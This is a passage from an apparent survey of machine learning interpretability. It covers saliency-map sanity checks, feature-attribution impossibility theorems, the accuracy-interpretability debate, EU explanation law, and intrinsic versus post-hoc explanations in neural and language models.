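|---|---|
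| Gradient: the slope for each pixel | Change substantially |
| GradCAM: a coarser map based on a late layer | Change substantially |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation: the gradient without the negative values that arise on the way back through the network | Hardly change |
| Guided GradCAM: the product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Hardly change |

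Guided backpropagation would show an engineer debugging Inception nearly the same map even if the network had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Because objects have edges, the detector's output often looks like a sensible explanation.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input are misleading in another way. Both depend on the pixel's own value as well as the slope. The background pixels of a handwritten digit are zero, so with a baseline of zero the map is blank there and shows the shape of the digit whatever the network computes. On Inception, the correlation between the old and new rankings of pixels fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. But the maps still looked similar when the signs of the scores were ignored, so an analyst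 who judged them by eye would probably miss the change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results depend on the task. A picture of a single digit has nothing else to highlight, so a correct map of a trained network may resemble the map of a random one. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for a network trained to about 77 percent accuracy, whereas they highlighted both parts of the picture for an untrained network.

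Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned, but it still isn't useful on the original tasks, where its maps were nearly the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores the model. But they conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass on their tasks.

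Researchers still use the test to check new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes image classifiers with more readable maps, reports that its maps change greatly after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a method could respond to every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

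### When explanations disagree

Two explanation methods can both depend on the model and still give different explanations. Fleisher says that LIME and SHAP may pick out different features as the most important for the same output, and cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues as evidence that such disagreements happen often.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The local slopes and Shapley values of the bank's risk score differed because they measure different things. But if the bank reported "the most important feature" without saying what it measured, it could choose whichever method gave the more convenient answer, and the applicant would have no way to object.

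Researchers also have no accepted way to decide which explanation method is best. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that there is no standard measure for comparing even LIME with its close variant xLIME.

Explanations can also change when the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The researchers checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. If income and spending carry nearly the same information, one good network may rely mostly on income and another, equally good, mostly on spending. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and spending first for the other. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must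 keep the same order for both networks, so a ranking that is complete and stable will be unfaithful to one of them.

The theorem matters most to someone who wants to use a ranking to learn which features are important in general. An applicant rejected by one particular network doesn't need stability, because the explanation only has to be true of that network.

### What a feature score cannot reveal

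A refused applicant may want to know whether slightly more or less debt would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer such questions.

Their theorem applies to every method with two properties. The method is complete, which here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the baseline:

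$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

It is also linear, meaning that if the model just adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a bank has one of two models, both of which use only debt. The applicant owes one year's income, and the baseline is someone with no debt. In the first model, the risk score rises steadily from 0 to 3 as debt rises to one year's income, and continues to rise after that. In the second, it rises from 0 to 4 at a debt of 0.8 years' income, then falls to 3 at one year and 2.5 at 1.1 years. Both models give the applicant 3 and the baseline 0, so any complete method gives debt a score of 3 in both. But a little more debt raises the risk in the first model and lowers it in the second, and nobody can tell from debt's score which model the bank has. By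 linearity, the example extends to models with many features.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about, so that the model's output can change slope between that range and those values. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a few straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and their feature scores do show which way the output moves.

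Suppose someone uses only the feature score to decide whether the output rises or falls near the applicant. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where it rises, and the sensitivity the lowest among models where it falls. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

No rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee a better result than a coin flip, which gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature has any local effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. A value of zero does not support that conclusion, because a model can give the same output for the patient and the baseline while its output varies sharply for inputs between them.

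This result covers the worst case, and real networks might bend less than the ones in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under suitable baselines. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, picked 20 test examples, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see how the output actually changed.

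SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The networks were small by current standards, so the experiments don't show how often the methods fail on larger ones.

Shapley values measure each feature's share of the difference from the baseline, and the theorem does not show that they measure it wrongly. It also does not rule out using local methods for local questions. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably separates features that matter from features that don't.

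The most dependable alternative is to run the model again. If the bank wants to know whether debt has any effect within a certain range, it can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If any effect would show up in at least a tenth of those values, the chance of missing it in 22 tries is at most $0.9^{22}$, or about 10 percent. This works only if the output cannot change too abruptly, because otherwise the effect could be confined to a tiny interval that the random values miss. It also takes many more runs when many features may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to find out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms.

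### Checking a predicted change

These results suggest a practical way to measure faithfulness by using the explanation to predict what would happen if something changed, then making the change and checking whether the prediction holds. The applicant with three late payments and debts equal to one year's income has a risk score of 3, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 2.

| Explanation | Predicted change | Actual change |
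|---|---|---|
| The slope for debt is 3 | Another 0.1 years of debt adds 0.3 | 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, so it adds 0.3 |
| The Shapley value of debt is 1.5, with a baseline of no debt and no late payments | Removing the debt lowers the score by 1.5, averaged over both orders | It falls by 3 with late payments present and 0 without them, an average of 1.5 |
| One fewer late payment would secure the loan | The bank approves | The score is 2, so it approves |
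| In the secret formula, group A gets 3 extra points | Moving a 40-year-old from group B to group A adds 3 | It adds 0 |

As the last row shows, an experiment can refute a surrogate that matched every available score. Measuring fidelity on existing records could not reveal the error because no one in group A was 40. The second row shows why the prediction has to fit the method. Someone who misread the Shapley value as the effect of paying off the debt would wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

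A common test for pictures and text is erasure. An analyst removes the pixels or words that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether this changes the output more than removing others does. Madsen and colleagues describe the main difficulty with this test. A picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may change because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

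One remedy is to also remove parts of the inputs during training, so that the network learns to handle incomplete ones. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their architecture. This makes erasure a fairer test of an explanation, and an analyst can then search for the explanation that scores best. Madsen and colleagues regard this as a new approach, neither intrinsic nor post-hoc, because the model remains complicated but its training prepares it for explanation. Only people who control the training can use it.

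Experiments on inputs can show which function a model computes, but two networks can compute the same function by different steps. Testing a claim about the steps requires changing the network itself. If an analyst thinks that a hidden unit carries information about late payments, the analyst can fix that unit's output and see whether late payments stop affecting the decision. The randomisation tests are a crude version of this, since they destroy whole layers at once.

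All these experiments require running the model on chosen inputs. The owner of COMPAS could check whether race is an input and, if it is, change only that entry and recalculate the score. Outsiders cannot do this because they have only the scores of real defendants, which is why they still disagree about which surrogate is true to the model.

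## Whether interpretable models are less accurate, and what else they cost

If the bank's two-question tree were as accurate as its network, the bank could use the tree and would not need to explain the network. The case for explaining black boxes therefore depends on black boxes offering something that readable models cannot, which people usually assume is greater accuracy.

### A chart without data

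The best-known picture of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a chart in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme. It arranges types of model along a downward slope, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees at the other end. Rudin points out that the chart contains no data, has no units on its axes and isn't based on an experiment. A proper comparison would also need a fair choice of algorithms, because a difference in accuracy between CART, which dates from 1984, and a deep network from 2018 would reflect 34 years of progress as well as the effect of interpretability.

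Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income, debt and late payments. When such data is carefully prepared, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). Changing the settings of one algorithm can matter more than switching to another. Published comparisons may hide this, because reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

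Rudin's examples include a 2018 competition in which FICO, the credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model.

In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. Interpretability increased accuracy in this project, but a benchmark that uses the same finished table for every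 algorithm can't measure this kind of gain.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the use. Suppose a bank would be wrong 30 percent of the time if it approved every applicant, and the best complex model reduces this to 10 percent. A simple model that achieves nine tenths of that improvement is wrong 12 percent of the time. For 6,000 applicants, that means 120 more mistakes, which the bank might reasonably pay to avoid.

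### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin does not argue that the world is simple. The argument is that when a dataset allows many good models, some of them are probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, make this precise with the Rashomon set:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

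Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error in the class, and $\theta$ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 15 percent of the training examples and $\theta$ is 0.05, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 20 percent. The statistician Leo Breiman first applied the name to models. It comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

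Suppose a complex class contains $m$ simple models, scattered through it as if someone had picked them at random. If a fraction $r$ of the complex class is accurate, the chance that none of the simple models is accurate is at most

$$(1-r)^m$$

With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053 percent reduces this chance to about 0.5 percent. With 1,000, the ratio has to be a hundred times larger for the same reduction.

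The bank would still have to find a good simple model using limited data. Let $L(f_2^*)$ be the true error of the best complex model, meaning its error on all possible applicants, and suppose some simple model has a true error at most $\gamma$ higher. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the best simple model on the training data has a training error of at most

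$$L(f_2^*) + \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of records. With 6,000 records and $\epsilon$ at 0.005, the last term is about two percentage points. Training error is also a better guide to performance on new applicants when the class is small, since a small class has fewer ways to fit noise.

Semenova and colleagues call the assumption that simple models are a random sample of complex ones artificial, and real simple models are not such a sample. Another of their theorems assumes instead that every accurate complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$, as when a decision tree closely approximates a smooth curve with a series of steps. It also assumes that similar models have similar errors. Two complex models more than $2\delta$ apart cannot both be within $\delta$ of the same simple model, so a Rashomon set that contains many complex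 models this far from each other must have many simple models in or near it.

To see whether this happens in practice, Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees with seven levels of questions, using a tolerance of five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, the five algorithms' accuracies were within about five points of each other, and all five did about as well on test data as on training data.

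Before a long search for a small model, the bank can therefore run several standard algorithms as a quick check. If they all do about equally well on new records, an accurate simple model probably exists. If a complex algorithm clearly does better, the bank has a reason to use it.

### Limits of the argument

The largest ratio in the experiment was about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, the random-sample calculation would require some 10³⁹ simple models to guarantee an accurate one, so the evidence for real datasets is the correlation between larger ratios and similar accuracy rather than the calculation.

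A tolerance of five percentage points is also generous, since a simple model can belong to the Rashomon set and still make 300 more mistakes than the best model among 6,000 applicants. And a mathematically simple class of models is not necessarily readable. Nobody can follow linear models with 5,000 engineered features, although they are simpler than large neural networks by most mathematical measures.

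The theory guarantees nothing if the Rashomon set is small. On two datasets with very small ratios, the accuracy of the five algorithms varied widely. On two others, of banknotes and handwritten digits, all five did well despite the small ratio. Similar accuracy across algorithms therefore suggests a large Rashomon set but does not prove it.

Noise in the data can make the set larger. Suppose the bank predicts default from a single number and refuses everyone on one side of a cutoff. Half the applicants default, and the numbers for defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of the same width. The last column of this table gives the range of cutoffs whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest possible.

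| Distance between the centres of the curves | Lowest possible error | Range of good cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 40.1% | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 2 standard deviations | 15.9% | 0.6 standard deviations |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.1% | 2.0 standard deviations |

If the curves are far apart, almost any cutoff between them works. If they overlap heavily, moving the cutoff corrects nearly as many mistakes as it causes. Semenova and colleagues find numerically that the range of cutoffs that work about equally well is narrowest when the centres are about two standard deviations apart. They suggest that data on rearrests, and perhaps on loan defaults, resemble the heavily overlapping case, because the outcome depends on many chance events after the prediction, such as a borrower falling ill or losing a job.

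Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, report that Rashomon ratios are often large for tabular data from criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education, where readable models matter a great deal. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, also make their case particularly for noisy tabular problems. But when a readable model matches a black box because the data are noisy, neither predicts very well. The three-rule list and COMPAS, for instance, were both wrong about a third of the time.

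### Results on tabular data

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This refutes the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a readable model gives up on a particular dataset.

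The loss in accuracy from using an interpretable model varies a lot. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1 scores for logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Macro F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A perfect model scores 100.

| Task | Better of logistic regression and tree | XGBoost | Difference |
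|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank | 73.5 | 75.0 | 1.5 |
| Credit risk | 70.1 | 71.6 | 1.5 |
| Income above $50,000 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 2.8 |
| Spam | 92.1 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Car evaluation | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 |
| Type of forest | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 |
| Phases of a gesture | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |

The two financial tasks at the top fit Rudin's claim well. The difference is largest on the gesture data, which are measurements of movement. A single movement measurement means less by itself than an applicant's debt does, so the result is consistent with Rudin's restriction of the claim to meaningful features.

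Additive models, which this table leaves out, can outperform both of its readable models. Liyanage and Thayasivam give figures that the developers of the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, published in its documentation. Given one person who earns more than $50,000 and one who doesn't, the explainable boosting machine ranked the higher earner first 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.7 percent for XGBoost and 90.7 percent for logistic regression. It also equalled XGBoost at detecting credit card fraud and scored 89.8 percent on a small heart disease dataset, compared with XGBoost's 85.1 percent.

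*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. As an extreme example, suppose borrowers default exactly when an odd number of three conditions hold, and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing any two of the conditions leaves the chance of default at 50 percent. An additive model with pairwise terms can therefore do no better than guessing, but a tree with eight leaves is always right. So a poor result from one readable model does not show that a black box is necessary, because another readable model may be accurate.

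Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable models, nine that predict numbers and seven that predict yes or no, on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines did best at predicting numbers, though symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly worse. For yes-or-no predictions, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage, a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did poorly, and the others had no stable ranking. The characteristics of a yes-or-no dataset also gave little indication of which method would do best on it.

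Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models with one another and found trade-offs among them. Adding squares and products of the features made linear models more accurate but much longer. Symbolic regression fell behind on larger datasets, probably because its bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. Provably optimal trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate. Because the comparison included no black boxes, it doesn't show what a bank would gain from using one.

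### Tabular foundation models

Since Rudin wrote, tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate black boxes on many tables. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets. The bank gives it the table of past loans and the new applications, and it predicts the outcomes in one pass, without further training.

*TabArena*, a regularly updated benchmark from 2025, compares explainable boosting machines with boosted trees and foundation models. In its published ranking, explainable boosting machines ranked above random forests and below the leading boosted-tree programs. Foundation models did especially well on smaller datasets. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ranking for 36 small datasets, as retrieved in June 2026, in which tuned versions of the boosted-tree programs CatBoost and XGBoost were only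 eighth and ninth.

Rankings like this count wins regardless of margin. The site rates CatBoost at 1362 and XGBoost at 1324, on a scale like the one for chess players. If the scale works as it does in chess, CatBoost should win about 55 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes it avoids. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* gives recent foundation models a win rate of about 83 percent on 189 classification tasks, which has the same limitation.

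The analyst firm AIMultiple published average scores for how often models rank a positive case above a negative one. On small datasets with only numerical features, the best foundation model scored 93.7 percent and logistic regression 91.2 percent. On small datasets that also had categories such as occupation, logistic regression scored 77.5 percent. On large numerical datasets, the three best foundation models averaged 99.6 percent and XGBoost 97.0 percent, so XGBoost ranked the negative case higher about seven times as often.

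An interpretable model that is as accurate as XGBoost may therefore no longer be as accurate as the best black box. This doesn't refute Rudin's argument, since we can infer little about one loan portfolio from averages over many datasets. But the 2018 evidence that an interpretable model loses no accuracy needs to be checked against newer black-box models.

Researchers are also trying to make foundation models more readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last step of one with a weighted average of past outcomes:

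$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If three past loans have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first ended in default, the predicted risk is 50 percent. On 55 datasets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models. An applicant could see how much each past loan counted. But the network still determines which borrowers count as similar in a way nobody can read, so only the last step is intrinsically interpretable.

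### Images and text

For images and sound, Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm affects accuracy and that deep learning has a large advantage. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so a short list of important pixels would not make a classifier readable. Rudin therefore uses a different definition of interpretability for images. Some networks identify a bird's species by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a particular sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on, though harder to train. They use the comparisons to make their predictions, but a deep network still computes the similarities.

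High accuracy on test images can also be misleading. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word describes the equipment, not the patient's lungs, so the network could become much less accurate when a hospital buys new machines. Part of a black box's apparent advantage may come from such cues.

No small decision tree or point score can do what a large language model does with text. The practical question is how much of the language model people can make interpretable, and how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

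### Time, expertise and secrecy

Interpretable models often take longer to train. Billa and colleagues found that provably optimal trees took about a hundred times as long as ordinary ones. Liyanage and Thayasivam needed four minutes to train an explainable boosting machine on the income data with the default settings, and under half a minute after tuning them. Such training times would matter little to a bank that retrains its model once a month.

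Post-hoc explanations also take computing time for each new applicant. Garouani and colleagues say that common programs for LIME and SHAP do not scale well, and that many companies have struggled to produce explanations quickly enough for their users. Some global explanations also require a local explanation of every record first. A small tree takes longer to train, but explaining its predictions then takes no extra computing time.

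Interpretable models usually cost more in expert time than in computing. Someone has to decide what would make a model readable in a particular field, prepare meaningful features and find a model that satisfies the constraints. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a point score by hand before using RiskSLIM. If the data is clean and complete, training a black box is much easier, and many organisations have nobody trained to build an interpretable model. Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is convincing for bail decisions but not for film recommendations, where the stakes are low.

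Companies can also lose income by publishing a model. The owner of COMPAS charges for its scores, but nobody would pay for the three-rule list, which is about as accurate. Rudin thinks secrecy lets companies profit from a model without being responsible for its mistakes, since a prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a score while the company that sold it loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good when other measurements showed it was dangerous. Outsiders could not find out why. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed the technology if it had been required to publish it.

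Another argument for secrecy is that people who know the rules can game them. Rudin answers that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score also become better borrowers. This is true of paying off debt, but not of changing features that only correlate with repayment, such as the time of day when someone applies, because applicants can change those without becoming more reliable. Publishing a model therefore restricts which features it can safely use, which may reduce its accuracy.

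Keeping the black box and adding an explanation also has a drawback, because the bank then has two models to check. If an explanation looks strange, the network, the surrogate or both may be at fault. Rudin adds that black boxes are hard to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to allow for themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas anyone could see it in a published formula.

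### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but not a right to a readable model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and it entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Rudin objected in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

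The Court of Justice of the European Union partly settled what companies must explain about automated decisions in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may meet this requirement, but just sending a complex formula does not. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

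Under this ruling, a bank with a linear model of 5,000 weights could not comply just by sending applicants the weights. A bank with a neural network might comply by giving a counterfactual, which it can check by running the network. But a surrogate that adds points for group membership, when the real formula does not, would describe a procedure that nobody applied. The ruling therefore requires some faithfulness, but not an intrinsically interpretable model.

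Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those for credit scoring, when a decision that relies on them has legal or similarly serious effects. Like the GDPR, Article 86 allows black boxes. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the article to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

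Rudin proposes a stricter rule under which nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies would have to show that no such model exists, and governments or charities could pay a lump sum for developing public ones. Rudin admits that applying the rule too broadly might drive companies away from useful work. The rule would also need a definition of "equally well". If a difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough to justify a black box, the rule will rarely prevent one. A company that wants to sell a black box also has little reason to search hard for an interpretable model that matches it.

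A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank might have to report that its network is right 90 percent of the time and its best small decision tree 88 percent, and a regulator could ask whether a gain of two percentage points justifies using a model that nobody can read.

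## Neural networks and language models that fit neither kind

People who call a model intrinsically interpretable are usually answering three questions at once:

- Constraint: did anyone restrict the model's form or training so that people could understand it?
- Computation: is the explanation part of what computes the output?
- Timing: did people settle the form and vocabulary of the explanation before training, or construct the explanation afterwards?

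The answers are yes, yes and before for the bank's two-question tree, and no, no and after for the surrogate tree that imitates the bank's network. The terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" are enough to describe these two combinations. In neural networks and language models, the answers often occur in other combinations.

| Case | Constraint | Computation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-question tree | Yes | Yes | Before |
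| Surrogate tree for a network | No | No | After |
| Attention weights | Usually not | Yes, but over mixed information | Before |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | Yes, but concepts may carry extra information | Before |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | After |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Yes | Yes | After |
| Chain-of-thought text | Usually not | Partly | After training, but before the answer |
| Concepts in Steerling-8B | Yes | Yes, at the last step | Before for some concepts, after for others |

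Published definitions rely on different columns of this table, so two writers can agree on all the facts about a method and still classify it differently. Milani and colleagues look at constraint and call a model intrinsically interpretable if it was built to be understood. Gao and colleagues look at computation and propose testing whether changing the readable part changes the output. Molnar looks at timing and counts every method applied after training as post-hoc.

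### Complaints about the categories

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that classify explanation methods. Many of them present their categories as mutually exclusive when they are not. One popular scheme divides methods into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation, but LIME plausibly belongs in all four. The papers put LIME under surrogate models, simplification or feature importance, although the first two are names for the same thing. They also contradict each other. One classifies integrated gradients as a gradient method and DeepLIFT, which also scores features, as a perturbation method, while another does the reverse.

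Speith keeps the distinction between models that are explainable from the start and methods that explain a model later, but treats it as one of several dimensions. The others include how a method works, what it produces and in what format. A method can fall into more than one category on many of these dimensions.

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, calls the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods "inherently problematic". One reason is that "post-hoc" has two meanings. For a local method, such as computing a gradient, it means after the model has produced an output. For a global method, such as fitting a surrogate to the whole network, it means after training. Søgaard also found that surveys disagreed about four of the six methods that more than one survey had classified. One of these disagreements is about whether LIME is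 only local or also global, so it doesn't count against the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods.

Søgaard also objects that some probes are hard to classify as intrinsic or post-hoc. A probe is a small classifier that tries to detect some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activations. Researchers normally train it on a finished network, but they could also train it alongside the network during the last pass through the data. This case is easier to classify if the three questions are asked separately, because only the timing is a matter of degree. The network doesn't use the probe to compute its output, whenever the probe was trained. Whether the network is constrained depends on whether the probe's errors also adjust the network's weights.

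Søgaard would replace the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods with one between forward methods, which run the network from input to output, and backward methods, which send gradients or relevance scores from output to input. This is easier to apply, but it puts reading attention weights in the same class as fitting LIME's local surrogate. The network uses its attention weights to compute the output but doesn't use LIME's surrogate, and this difference is what someone who has to rely on the explanation most needs to know.

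### Attention weights

Attention is a way for a network to combine information from different positions in a text. In the older form of it, a recurrent network first reads the sentence and produces a list of numbers $h_i$ for each word. The model then computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each position and adds up the lists:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The output depends on $c$, so the weights are part of the computation, and anyone can read them. Researchers often interpreted them as showing which words mattered.

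Suppose a recurrent network judges the review "The film was not good" to be negative, and its attention weights are 0.80 for "good" and 0.05 for "not". Deleting "not" could still reverse the output. The network had already read "not" when it produced its internal representation of "good", so that representation may encode "not good". Madsen and colleagues, in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give this mixing as the reason attention weights don't necessarily measure the importance of words. The weights do correctly describe how the model combines its internal representations.

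Neural module networks have a similar weakness. They answer a question by composing a short program, such as one that finds the numbers in a passage, filters them and returns the largest. A person can read the program, but each step is a neural network, and nothing guarantees that the step called "filter" only filters.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes people's own concepts part of the network. One part of it, $\phi$, turns the input $x$ into scores for a list of concepts, and a second part, $\psi$, computes the output from those scores alone:

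$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

A bank could use one to read loan application letters. The concepts might be "has a steady job" and "has other debts", and $\psi$ might be a weighted sum. Training requires letters that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right decision. A loan officer who sees that the model has missed an applicant's job can correct that concept's score and get a new decision.

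The main problem is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information not covered by its name. Suppose $\phi$ gives "steady job" a score of 0.9 for applicants who own their homes and 0.6 for those who rent, although all of them have steady jobs. If the weight is 5, home owners get 4.5 points and renters get 3. The bank can truthfully report that setting the score to zero would lower an owner's total by 4.5 points, but the label "steady job" doesn't show that 1.5 of those points are for owning a home. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

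Leakage arises because training rewards $\phi$ for passing on anything that improves the final output. Training $\phi$ only on the concept labels, and $\psi$ on those labels instead of $\phi$'s scores, removes this reward. The model then loses any useful information that the list of concepts leaves out, so it may become less accurate.

Some designs recover the accuracy by adding a side channel, so that the output depends on the concepts and on numbers with no assigned meaning. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsic, but say that their explanations match the computation less closely. The classification is defensible because the concepts do affect the output, but it means that readers can't tell from the word "intrinsic" how much of the output depends on them.

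### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in a network that nobody designed to have them. A large network seems to represent more features than it has numbers in each layer, so it packs them into overlapping patterns, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder tries to separate them by approximating the layer's activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a long list:

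$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from the finished network, whose weights stay fixed. They then look at the texts that make each $a_j$ large and name the feature. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues mention a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is a post-hoc explanation by all three questions. The network never uses the autoencoder, which only approximates the network's activations. Researchers can replace the real activations with the approximation and measure how much worse the network's predictions become, but a small decline does not prove that the network uses the named features.

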